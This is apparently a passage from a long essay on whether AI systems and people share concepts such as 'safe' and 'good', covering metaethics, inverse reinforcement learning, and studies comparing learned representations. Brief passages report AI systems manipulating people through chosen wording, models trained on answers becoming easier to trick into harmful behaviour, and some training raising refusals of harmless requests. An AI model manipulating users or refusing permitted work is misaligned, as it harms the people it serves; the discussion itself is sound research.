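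Väyrynen doubts that value words are special here. It is hard to define "horse" or "red" in other terms, and anyone who tried to say which things are painful would probably need the concept of pain. If that difficulty kept outsiders from learning a word, they could not learn "horse" either. But an ordinary network trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset learns to recognise horses well, though partly from patterns that people cannot see.

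### What a successful prediction would show

If a network predicted people's judgments of cruelty or safety very accurately, even in new cases, this would be good evidence that, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith expected, the judgments follow a learnable pattern, at least for familiar kinds of cases.

A language model's success with value words would be weaker evidence that the pattern is purely descriptive. The model learns from text full of praise, blame and moral argument, so unlike McDowell's outsider, it may have learned the insiders' point of view along with their verdicts. A fairer test would use a network trained only on neutral descriptions with verdicts attached. For instance, researchers could train it on descriptions of drinking water labelled safe or unsafe, then give it a neutral account of dialysis and ask which water would be safe for dialysis.

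Passing this harder test would not show that the network's verdicts were right. People in Bangladesh called their wells safe before anyone tested them for arsenic, and a network that learned from those people would have made the same mistake. The network might also have found a pattern that isn't part of the word's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a value concept might match some description the way water matches H₂O, which people could discover only by investigation.

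A system could predict people's use of "good" perfectly and still have a similar word of its own that guides its choices but picks out different features. A thought experiment by the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons bears on whether the two words would mean the same thing.

### Moral Twin Earth

Horgan and Timmons argue against a causal theory of reference that Richard Boyd applied to moral words. On such theories, "water" refers to H₂O because H₂O regulates how people use the word, whatever they believe about water. Boyd thought "good" refers to a natural property in a similar way.

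In the early 1990s, Horgan and Timmons adapted Putnam's story about water to argue against this. Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes a version in which people on Earth call an option "good" if it produces the most happiness overall. On Moral Twin Earth, people call it "good" if they could will everyone to act in the same way, a test from Kant. Both communities use their judgments about what is "good" to decide what to do, usually act on them and regard them as especially important.

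Different properties regulate the two words, so the causal theory seems to imply that they refer to different things. If someone from Earth called it "good" to kill one innocent person to save many, and someone from Moral Twin Earth denied this, they could both be right. That conclusion is natural in Putnam's story, but Horgan and Timmons think the two people would clearly be disagreeing about the same thing.

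Some philosophers distrust this intuition. Jorn Sonderholm argued in 2013 that it is unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons answered him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Others, including David Plunkett and Tim Sundell, argue that people can genuinely disagree even when their words refer to different things. One water board might call water "safe" if it has less than 10 micrograms of arsenic, and another if it has less than 50. They could still have a real dispute about whether to close a well, since they can't both get their way.

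Väyrynen replies that critics have overlooked part of Boyd's theory. Boyd held that a word refers to a property only if the causal links between them tend to make what people say with the word more accurate about that property over time. Väyrynen therefore considers what would happen if both communities kept learning and reasoning without bias. If their uses of "good" converged, they had very likely been talking about one property all along and had rival theories of it. Boyd's theory would then fit the intuition that they disagree. If their uses never converged, the communities must also have differed in the role of the word, their starting beliefs or their methods of reasoning. Väyrynen thinks it would then no longer be clear that they meant the same thing.

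The argument is persuasive where the communities converge but harder to accept where they don't, because people who have argued for decades without converging usually think they still disagree. Still, Boyd's condition is another reason to look at how an AI system responds to laboratory reports, not only at the features it relies on now.

### Words that guide action

Perhaps the two communities seem to disagree because their words have the same role. *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (Eklund 2026) uses the term "normative role" for whatever distinguishes the use of words like "ought" from that of ordinary descriptive words. The role of "ought" might include settling what to do and justifying criticism of people who do otherwise. If this role determined what the word referred to, any two words with the same role would refer to the same property, however differently people applied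 them. People on Earth and Moral Twin Earth would then genuinely disagree.

Eklund presented this idea in a 2017 book as the best hope for what he calls ardent realism, the view that reality itself favours some ways of acting over others. He is not confident that it works. It can seem mysterious how a word's role in guiding action could determine which property it picks out, and leading theories of reference are based on other factors, such as causes. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that even if the idea were true, it would not help to establish ardent realism.

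If a word's role in guiding action does not fix what it refers to, a community could have a word "ought*" that guides their actions exactly as "ought" guides ours but refers to something else. In a review of Eklund's 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts*, McPherson discusses a character called Bad Guy who belongs to such a community. When we tell him that he ought not to have done something, he correctly answers that he did what he ought* to have done. If we say that there are good reasons to go by "ought", he can reply that there are good reasons* to go by "ought*". Neither side may be making a mistake, and any word we might use to ask which concept is better seems to belong to one side or the other. McPherson calls this symmetry alarming. Eklund may accept that there is no further question about which side is right.

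He also thinks a similar problem might remain even if role did fix reference. A more exotic community might guide its actions by a system of concepts with no counterparts of "ought" or "right". People who learned about this community could still wonder whether to use its system or their own, and would have just as much trouble stating the question.

### When "safe" has the same role but follows other features

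Suppose the filter-and-chlorine system uses "safe" to guide action as people do. It won't approve a plant it calls unsafe, and it warns the public if someone else builds one. But it calls one plant safe even though its water contains a lot of arsenic. Whether the system has made a mistake depends on what fixes the reference of its word "safe".

| What fixes the reference | What the system's "safe" refers to | Its verdict on the plant |
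|---|---|---|
| The feature that regulates its use of the word now | Having a fine filter and a chlorine stage | True, but not about safety |
| A tendency to become more accurate about some property | Safety, if evidence of harm improves its use of the word; otherwise unclear | False, if the word refers to safety |
| The role of the word in guiding action | Safety | False |

The town gets the same water whether the system has a false belief or a separate concept, "safe*". When the system's concept plays the same role as ours, picking out different features can even be more serious, because the system acts on its judgments. People could more easily ignore a system that only labelled plants.

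Disagreements about less contaminated water may be harder to resolve. The system and the town might agree on how much arsenic a well contained, how many people would fall ill and what treatment would cost, but still disagree on whether the water was safe enough. No further measurement would show which was right. In this respect value words seem harder to share than "arsenic" or "horse", though people have the same difficulty with each other.

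It is also unclear how much of a value word's role for humans a machine could share. McPherson complains that Eklund never describes normative role in much detail. People may feel guilty when they break a safety rule, and others may resent them for it. If these feelings are part of the role of "safe", a system without them would match that role only partly, which might not be enough to determine what the word refers to.

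### Extending concepts as people would

*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) focuses more on how AI systems will apply value words to new cases than on what those words refer to. Carlsmith thinks that applying concepts to new cases is one of the main things philosophers do. For instance, a philosopher might propose that knowledge is justified true belief, then test this definition on cases where someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. The philosopher adjusts the definition, and sometimes the intuitions about particular cases, until they fit together. An AI system that relies on human concepts will have to do something similar in cases outside its training.

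Carlsmith suspects that some of the methods people use to extend value concepts to new cases are particular to humans. For example, there may be no uniquely correct way to extend existing moral practices to the question of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People may still want AI systems to extend these practices in a human way, even though they don't fully understand what that way is. Teaching a system to do this might be more like introducing it to a culture than teaching it mathematics. It would also raise the question of whose culture, because people differ in how they would extend their concepts.

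People have already had to extend the word "clean" in this way. When American towns began adding fluoride to tap water in the 1940s, people had to decide whether a substance added to protect teeth made the water less clean. Chemists could measure the fluoride, but that didn't settle the question, and people still disagree about it.

McDowell doubted that an outsider could learn to apply a community's value words to new cases as insiders do. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI systems to be able to do human-like philosophy, and worries more about whether they will do it when they make decisions. Training them to do so is difficult, partly because philosophical answers are hard to check. Moral philosophers don't get the kind of feedback forecasters get when they learn whether their predictions came true. Carlsmith suggests training systems on good examples of people applying a principle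 to a new case, and studying how the systems' views change on reflection.

He does not think the match has to be exact. A system with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", and a slightly inhuman way of extending it, might still be honest in the cases that matter. Nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that a system should not kill people or lie about its motives. Strange cases may also be less important. People who value life need not care much whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation counts as alive. When a system is unsure, it can often ask.

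Manipulation is the exception that worries Carlsmith most. Highly capable systems may become far better at predicting and controlling people's responses than parents are with children or advertisers with customers. Existing ideas about what counts as manipulation may not cover what such systems can do, and asking people may not help. A system might predict that someone would approve of its plan if asked one way and object if asked another, so its choice of wording would influence the answer. Carlsmith would leave many of the hardest questions until safe but less human-like systems can help people work on them, but he doubts that manipulation can wait, because those systems may already be able to manipulate the people they are helping.

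## The view that concepts must be aligned before values

AI systems have to learn what people value largely from what people say and do, and both depend on how people understand their situation. Someone who doesn't know about a bike lane may stand in it while waiting to cross the road. An observer who assumed they knew about it might conclude they wanted to be hit by a bicycle. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, use this example to argue that what people value, and even what they can value, depends on the concepts they are using at the time. Someone with no concept of a bike lane can't want to keep out of one. A system that tries to learn people's values must therefore learn their concepts too.

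In their 2024 position paper, Rane and colleagues describe how mismatched concepts can prevent agreement even when everyone means well. An adult and a young child who confuses volume with height might both want to share juice fairly but disagree about who has more. Their most serious example is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian, which they attribute to the car having no concept of crossing a street away from a crosswalk. Such a car could hit a pedestrian even if it placed an enormous value on pedestrians' lives.

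*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) similarly argues that people and AI systems can compare or contest value judgments only once each can process how the other represents the situation. It accepts that current training methods work where the two already represent things similarly enough.

### Working out what someone wants

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning uses rewards to shape behaviour. An observer watches someone act and looks for the reward function R, a score for each outcome, that best explains what they did. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers have used it to train machines to play video games by watching people. It has an advantage over plain imitation because goals carry over to new situations, so someone who avoids spinach at home will probably avoid it in a restaurant.

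The observer applies Bayes' rule:

P(R | behaviour) = P(behaviour | R) × P(R) / P(behaviour)

Here P(R) is how plausible the goal seemed beforehand, and P(behaviour | R) is how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way. To estimate the second, the observer has to assume something about what the person expects each action to lead to. The standard method assumes that they know how the world works and plan nearly perfectly. Rane and colleagues instead assume that people plan with a simplified picture of the world, which they call a construal. If T describes what each action really leads to, the construal T′ describes what the person expects, and the observer infers the goal and the construal together:

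P(R, T′ | behaviour) = P(behaviour | R, T′) × P(R, T′) / P(behaviour)

Suppose that someone walks past a tap and fills their bottle at another one much further away. There are three possible explanations.

| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of passing the near tap | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They dislike the near tap | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 42% |
| They want the nearest drinkable water but think the near tap undrinkable | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.216 | 51% |
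| They want the nearest drinkable water and know the near tap is drinkable | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 7% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.424. An observer who ignores the possibility of a mistaken belief compares only two explanations. This observer gives a probability of 0.8 to the person wanting the nearest drinkable water and knowing that the near tap supplies it, and 0.2 to the person disliking the tap. Comparing 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 with 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, the observer becomes 82% sure that the person dislikes the tap. The observer might then recommend removing it, although a sign saying "drinking water" would probably be more useful.

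The more careful observer still doesn't know which explanation is right. A person who dislikes the tap is as likely to pass it as one who distrusts it, so the ratio of the two explanations' probabilities stays at 0.20 to 0.24 however often the person walks by. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) claims more generally in its title that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to work out what an irrational agent wants.

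Putting up the sign would help. Suppose the person believes it and uses the near tap the next day. If someone who dislikes the tap would do this 10% of the time, and anyone who wants the nearest drinkable water would do it 95% of the time, the probability that the person dislikes the tap falls from 42% to 7%. The probability that they had been mistaken rises to 82%.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model this kind of exchange as a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but the robot doesn't know at first what earns it. In the best strategies, the person teaches and the robot actively learns. They prove that a person who acts as if the robot weren't there generally does worse than one who helps it learn.

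The person at the tap may have the same concept of drinkable water as the observer and be wrong about one tap. Many of Rane and colleagues' examples are of this sort, such as a driver who changes lanes without seeing a car in the blind spot, or a surgeon who unknowingly leaves an instrument in a patient. Their formula would also cover someone who used a different standard of drinkability, but it doesn't distinguish a different concept from a false belief or a lapse of attention. They make a good case for modelling how people see their situation, which is a broader aim than matching their concepts.

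### How large the mistake can be

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much a system can lose by ignoring construals. They compare two systems that learn from the same person, only one of which allows for the person's construal, and measure the gap between the total rewards the two would earn in the real task:

gap ≤ d × γ × R_max / (1 − γ)²

R_max is the size of the largest reward or penalty, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. The mismatch d, which ranges from 0 to 2, is the largest difference, for any single action in any situation, between what the action does and what the person expects. With γ at 0.9, the limit is 90 × d × R_max, and with γ at 0.99 it is 9,900 × d × R_max. A small misunderstanding can therefore lead to large losses when the distant future matters.

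The formula comes from *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which was motivated by cases such as a car that learns from demonstrations on a car with different technical characteristics. The paper shows that no smaller limit would hold in general. But the formula gives only the maximum possible gap, which is not very informative for big misunderstandings. If someone takes an open passage for a wall, d is 2, and with γ at 0.9 the formula allows a gap of 180 × R_max, even though total rewards can't differ by more than 20 × R_max whatever the two systems do. For mistakes like this, simulations are better evidence than the formula.

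### Overlooked shortcuts

Rane and colleagues simulated people walking through mazes towards a pink or a yellow goal. Blue blocks, each three squares by three, stood in the way. Some blocks contained light blue squares, called notches, which people could walk through. Each simulated person preferred one of the goals and either understood the notches or treated every block as solid. This made four types of person, and each type walked through three mazes.

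The difficult type of person preferred the pink goal but overlooked the notches. In one maze, they reached the pink goal without using a notch. In the other two, the pink goal seemed walled off, so they went to the yellow one. An inverse reinforcement learning program built on the assumption that everyone understood notches inferred with great confidence that this person preferred yellow. A program that inferred preferences and construals together correctly inferred a preference for pink. The two programs did equally well on people who understood notches.

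The researchers then showed replays of the same walks to 100 human participants and asked whether each walker knew about the notches and whether they preferred pink. For three of the types, 98% or 99% of participants identified the preferred goal. For the difficult type, 70% did, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Across the four types, the participants' answers correlated at 0.970 with those of the program that inferred both knowledge and preferences, and at 0.757 with those of the program that inferred only preferences.

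Those correlations rest on only four points, and most of the difference between them comes from the difficult type. The instructions also gave participants a lot of help by explaining that notches were hard to see, that some walkers might not be paying attention to them, and that walkers always chose their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. The study shows that most people can reason about someone else's construal after such a hint, but not how often they do so unprompted. The successful program had even more help, because its designers had specified which feature people might overlook. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations contain countless such features and that a hard-coded list would not be enough.

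### Which comes first

The successful program inferred what the walker had failed to notice partly from what the walker wanted. The maze where the pink goal was open to everyone showed what the walker wanted, and this explained the detours in the other two mazes. The word "prerequisite" suggests a different order, in which a system should learn people's concepts first and their values afterwards.

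How people construe a situation also depends on their goals. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) proposes that people represent a problem in just enough detail to solve it, weighing how useful each detail is against the effort of keeping it in mind. The theory predicted which obstacles in a maze people were aware of and could later recall. For example, a driver who wants to overtake needs to think about the car in front and any car in the passing lane, but can ignore one parked at the roadside. A driver looking for a parking space would represent the same road differently. This fits Miles's argument that people's values guide how they revise their concepts.

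If concepts and goals shape each other, a system has to learn them together, and this can be hard even with plenty of data. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers who differed in how much they tended to ignore traffic cones, parked cars and ice, then tried to infer each driver's biases from 125 drives. They estimated the bias about cones more accurately than the bias about parked cars. Hitting a cone carried a small penalty, while hitting a parked car carried a penalty ten times as large and ended the drive. The simulated drivers usually paid attention to anything very dangerous, whatever their bias, so the bias about parked cars affected their driving less. An observer may therefore learn least about the biases that would do the most harm. The researchers also applied the method to traffic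 scenes from real roads, again with simulated drivers.

### Learning values from similar actions

A system that sees the same similarities as people might make fewer mistakes while learning their values. If people object when such a robot steals a sweet, it should also avoid other actions they would regard as similar, without having to try each one. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, using simple learning programs and 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office.

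People rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten scales: morality, compassion, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, social status, popularity, enjoyability and difficulty. They also judged how similar the actions were. Each learning program had a fixed table of similarities from a language model, and the researchers measured how closely this table matched people's similarity judgments.

The task was a multi-armed bandit, in which a program learns the rewards of different actions by trying them. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program chose one of ten actions and received a reward close to that action's average human rating. Only 25 of the 50 actions were available in this phase. The researchers then tested the program on the other 25 without further feedback. They recorded its average reward and how many bad actions it chose, meaning those that people had rated below 50.

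On the unfamiliar actions, programs with more human-like similarities earned higher rewards for nine of the ten scales, with correlations ranging from 0.23 for enjoyability to 0.63 for morality. These programs also chose fewer bad actions. Difficulty was the exception, perhaps because what people find difficult depends so much on their own abilities. When the researchers gradually blended the language models' similarities with the human ones, performance improved, which is better evidence of a causal link than the correlations alone.

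The evidence that the programs learned more safely is mixed. During the first phase, programs with more human-like similarities chose fewer bad actions for six of the scales but slightly more bad actions for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty. The increase on those four scales disappeared when the researchers compared similarities among only the 25 actions available in that phase. The human similarities did not help with a deliberately trivial task, in which the reward was the number of characters in a description.

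Wynn and colleagues call human-like representations helpful but not sufficient for value alignment. The ratings they used came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and averaging the ratings hid any disagreement. They also tested nine large language models as learners, but these made so few bad choices that the task barely distinguished them. Each program kept the same similarities throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether a system should acquire human-like concepts before it learns values or while it learns them.

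In a later experiment, reported in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026), Li, Teng and colleagues trained four language models in two ways on the same 251,334 human moral judgments. One method, direct preference optimisation, trained a model to prefer the right answer to a moral question over a wrong one. The other adjusted the model's internal states, regardless of its answers, so that actions people had judged alike produced similar states. Training on answers improved the accuracy of the models' moral judgments more, but it made the models easier to trick into harmful behaviour, while training on internal states made them harder to trick. In one standard test on a model with eight billion parameters, training on internal states reduced the share of successful attacks from 26% to 15%, while training on answers raised it to about 38%.

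This is good evidence that a model can learn to give the right answers without organising moral cases as people do, and that the difference matters. But some of the benefit came from the training procedure itself, since a version with scrambled judgments achieved between a fifth and two thirds of the reduction in successful attacks, depending on the model. Three of the four models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests. And because the target similarities came from judgments of how right or wrong each action was, the method taught concepts and values at once.

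Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models to follow one value at a time and measured how this affected their support for other values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted these side effects (a correlation of 0.05), while similarity between a model's internal states as it applied the two values predicted them much better (0.45). This suggests that developers can't tell from the wording of a list of values alone what a model will learn from it. The study doesn't compare models with people, so it can't show whether human-like concepts would help.

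### Repairing a concept during the work

People rarely settle all their concepts before they start working together. Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026), in *Alignment Games*, propose that people and AI systems should also repair mismatches as they come up. Their main example is a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The system adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted less text and bolder shapes. If the person then asks for a "less childish" poster, the system might remove the cartoons and leave all the text.

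They suggest that the system should show how it has interpreted the request, in what they call a frame. A frame lists the attributes the system treats as relevant, the values it has assigned to them, how the attributes depend on each other, any fixed constraints, and which attributes matter most. The person can then correct the frame instead of guessing at a better prompt.

People can make such corrections, or "moves", at three levels. They can add information about the situation, for instance that the poster will hang in a school hallway. They can change how the system reasons, by asking it to imagine a child viewing the poster from the far end of the hallway. Or they can edit the frame directly, by telling the system to put readability ahead of novelty. An alignment game is a series of these moves and the responses to them. It succeeds when the remaining differences between the person's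 concepts and the system's no longer matter for the task. Some differences may be worth keeping because they suggest ideas that neither would have had alone.

The water-treatment system could start by showing that it counts a design as "clean" if it has a fine filter and a chlorine stage. An engineer would notice that arsenic removal was missing and add it. This would be much quicker than discovering the omission from a series of bad designs. It wouldn't help with a compound the engineer had never heard of, unless the system included that compound in what it showed.

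The frame may also be misleading. Subramonyam and colleagues say that it isn't meant to be a faithful record of what happens inside the system. A system might add arsenic to its frame and still accept every design with a filter and a chlorine stage, so the engineer would still have to test it on some arsenic-bearing wells. They also haven't tried the method with users, although they use it to reinterpret problems that users had with three existing programs for creating quizzes, computer art and essays. The proposal's main contribution to the debate is the idea that people and systems can start work before their concepts match, provided that their mistakes along the way are visible and easy to correct.

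### When the system sees more

Making a system's concepts more human could remove some of what makes it useful. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo defeated one of the world's best players with the help of a move that he said no human would have made. Rane and colleagues mention this game and accept that such behaviour may be highly desirable when people want discoveries. They are more concerned about systems used in everyday life, such as self-driving cars, where strange behaviour can be catastrophic.

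That distinction helps, but everyday systems can also be useful because they notice more than people do. A guide that construed the maze as the walker who overlooks notches does would lead the walker to the yellow goal. A guide that knew about the notches, and knew that the walker had overlooked them, could lead the walker to the pink goal they wanted. Similarly, before anyone tested the wells in Bangladesh, people there needed a system that could detect arsenic rather than one that judged wells as they did.

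Like the better guide, the program that inferred both preferences and construals kept an accurate map of the maze and a separate model of what the walker saw. A system can therefore learn human concepts without giving up its own, and the case for concept alignment is much stronger if concept alignment means learning in this way. Adjusting a system's own internal states to match people's, as Li and colleagues did, is more likely to make it lose some of its own concepts. Their models' scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than two percentage points, which is reassuring. But people wrote that test, so it might not reveal the loss of a distinction that people don't make.

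A system with both sets of concepts still has to decide which to act on. If the person at the tap is mistaken, telling them that the water is drinkable lets them decide for themselves. Quietly filling their bottle at the near tap would be worse, because there is a 42% chance that they dislike it. Telling them is harder when the system relies on a distinction they have no words for. If the person knows exactly what is in the water and has a stricter standard than the system, there is no mistake for the system to correct.

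## Evidence on whether learned representations match

The work needed to align concepts depends partly on how much people and machines already have in common. Researchers have compared the internal states of many neural networks, and have compared some networks' similarity judgements with those of thousands of people. Most of these comparisons use photographs of everyday things and short captions, so they provide more evidence about concepts like "dog" than about concepts like "safe".

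### Comparing systems whose units differ

Like Laakso and Cottrell, researchers today usually compare the relations between a network's internal states instead of its individual units. They give both systems the same n inputs and build an n-by-n table for each system. The entry in row i and column j is the similarity between that system's internal states for inputs i and j. The two tables are the same size even if the networks aren't, so researchers can compare networks of different sizes, or even a network that processes photographs with one that processes their captions.

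Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, measures how well the tables match overall. Researchers first shift each table so that every row and column averages zero. If K and L are the shifted tables, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum covers all the entries. The score is 1 if one table is a positive multiple of the other. Broad contrasts in the data, such as the one between animals and vehicles, tend to affect it most.

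The mutual nearest-neighbour score measures how much two systems agree on which inputs are most similar to each other. For each input, researchers list the k most similar other inputs according to each system and calculate the share of items that appear in both lists. They then average this share over all the inputs. If k is 10 and the lists have three items in common on average, the score is 0.3. The score doesn't measure how far away the neighbours are or how each system arranges the remaining inputs.

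Even unrelated systems will share a few neighbours by chance. With 1,000 photographs, each system's 10 nearest neighbours for a photograph come from the other 999, so any neighbour on the second system's list has a 10/999 chance of being on the first's. In general, the expected score with k neighbours and n photographs is k/(n − 1), which here is about 0.01.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

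Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained for different purposes on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only by its shadows. Pictures and captions are likewise partial records of the same events, and the hypothesis is that a network that learns enough from either will come to represent the events themselves.

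"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect learned representations to converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than work well for only a few. If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to find it. Training also favours simple solutions, which leaves fewer possible representations.

They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one picture and one caption. Imagine a network that learns to tell pairs of pictures that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. With enough data and capacity, the similarity it assigns to pictures a and b approaches, up to a constant,

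log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. If they would occur together 1% of the time by chance but actually do so 5% of the time, their similarity is log 5. In this world, two captions occur together exactly as often as the matching pictures, so a network that learns from captions learns the same similarities. Like the theorem about natural latents, the argument holds only if both learners have access to the same information. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

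Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 78 image networks and found that the ones that did well on more tasks were also more similar to each other. They then compared language models with image networks on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture and its caption, they compared the ten pictures that an image network represented as most similar with the ten captions that a language model represented as most similar. Language models that predicted text better matched the image networks more closely. But the best score was only about 0.16, so the two lists of ten had fewer than two items in common on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference.

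*Universal dimensions of visual representation* also supports some convergence. It examines more than 200,000 dimensions of the internal states of varied image networks. Some recur across different designs and training tasks, including some that encode meaning as well as simple visual patterns.

The networks may resemble each other partly because they all learned from people, and not only because they learned about the same world. People took the photographs, wrote the captions and decided what was worth recording. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people. These human influences might make shared concepts more likely in practice. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations of different kinds of data have a similar structure but objects to the Platonic explanation. It argues that the probabilities of events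 are not themselves a representation, so representations can't converge on them.

### Networks that look alike by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common.

One reason is width, the number of units in a layer. Suppose two networks produce only random noise. If the networks are wide, the state for each photograph is still far more similar to itself than to the state for any other photograph. Both similarity tables therefore have large entries on the diagonal, where each photograph is compared with itself, and CKA counts this as agreement. For n photographs and d units in each network, the score is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 photographs, two noise networks would score about 0.09 if they had 100 units each and about 0.8 if they had 4,000 each. The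 effect is smaller in real networks because their states are less evenly spread than noise, but it also grows with width.

Network depth can also inflate similarity scores. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks should match, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Deeper networks allow more comparisons, which makes a high score by chance more likely. If two unrelated layers have a 5% chance of scoring above some level, the best of 20 independent comparisons will exceed it 64% of the time. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the comparisons aren't fully independent, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

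Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a permutation test. They shuffle the captions so that each photograph is paired with a random one, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Many shuffles show what scores the two networks would get if their states were unrelated. The researchers take a threshold t that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed and rescale the real score s:

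corrected score = (s − t) / (1 − t)

Anything below the threshold counts as zero. If the real score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the corrected score is 0.2.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language models, using the same kind of Wikipedia data as Huh and colleagues. Before the correction, CKA scores rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase with model size. The correlation between the language model's ability and the share of nearest neighbours that matched stayed near 0.85. The distances did not match across models, even between near neighbours.

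Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on shared neighbourhoods, meaning which items they place close together, but find little evidence that they are converging on the same overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, because Aristotle wrote about relations between things. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis but still gives some support to the view that different learners arrive at the same concepts. Many everyday concepts depend on which things belong together, and two systems can agree on that without agreeing on how far apart the groups are.

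### Links without distances

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this conclusion mixes two distinctions: whether a measure is local or global, and whether it uses numerical distances or similarities. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA covers the whole arrangement and depends on numerical similarities. The contrast between them might therefore have little to do with local and global structure.

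To separate the two, You and colleagues devised a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, the method starts with 1,024 unconnected photographs and links the two that the network treats as most similar. It then keeps linking the closest remaining pair, skipping any two photographs that a chain of links already connects, until a tree of 1,023 links joins them all. The score is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees.

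After the same correction for chance, all 204 pairs of models had significantly similar trees, and the similarity generally rose with the models' capacity. You and colleagues then gave less credit for shared links when the two networks disagreed about their length. Each shared link counted for

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

where D₁ and D₂ are its lengths in the two networks, rescaled to make them comparable, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. With τ at 0.1, a link whose lengths differ by 10% counts for about 0.39. At this setting the models kept 39% of their average neighbour score and 35% of their average tree score. With τ at 0.01 they kept about 6% of each. The tendency for larger models to match better also weakened as the test became stricter.

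These results confirm that networks agree much less about distances than about which things go together. They also mean that the claim that only neighbourhoods converge needs revising, though perhaps less than it first seems, because the tree is partly a local measure. If no two distances are equal, the tree always contains the link between each photograph and its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. This may help explain why the tree scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the neighbour scores.

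Comparing similarity tables can't fully settle what a network's internal states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls this the disjunction problem and argues that measures like those behind the Platonic hypothesis can't solve it. If the designs in a collection that produced clean water were exactly those with both a filter and a chlorine stage, the table would be the same whether a state represented clean water or the two parts. The paper suggests studying how systems use their representations in different tasks.

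### Larger collections and finer distinctions

In a collection of 1,024 photographs, the 10 nearest neighbours of a photograph make up about 1% of the collection, so two networks may choose the same neighbour simply because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore repeated the comparison with up to 15 million photographs and captions. With more to choose from, the networks might make reasonable choices that no longer agree. An image network might match a photograph of a car to one of another car in the same pose, while a language model might match its caption to one about the same model of car in any pose.

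Koepke and colleagues compared each item's 10 nearest neighbours in an image network with those in a language model. The share that matched fell from 13.5% with 1,024 items to 0.8% with 15 million, though this was still far above chance. In the larger collection, pairs of image networks and pairs of language models matched on between 35% and 62% of neighbours. When the researchers instead set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, the match between images and text stayed about the same as the collection grew.

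An image network and a language model agree about broad categories but arrange the details differently. In a test on pictures from 1,000 categories, longer captions improved the match, but the gains levelled off at between 100 and 250 words. At that point, the full ordering of similarities matched only 51–58% as well between images and text as between two good image networks. The figure was 83–92% by CKA, a measure that depends more on broad contrasts.

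Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including some much newer than those in the original study. The newer models did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning but, contrary to the original trend, did not become more similar to the image network. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to plain text prediction. The researchers kept the image network fixed, so image and language models might still converge further if both improved.

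In the clean-water example, a neighbourhood of 1% of the 10,000 designs contains 100 designs. Two systems could agree exactly on a neighbourhood that contained all 50 designs with arsenic in the water and 50 safe ones, but disagree completely about which 50 had arsenic. Agreement on broad categories would therefore help people and a system discuss water treatment, but wouldn't guarantee agreement about arsenic.

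Comparing a network trained only on pictures with one trained only on text is a severe test. Many current systems learn from both, as most people do. The results fit Wentworth and Lorell's condition that translation is guaranteed only if learners share observations. They suggest that learners with different senses may still share a good deal of coarse structure, and that the fine structure depends more on what each has observed.

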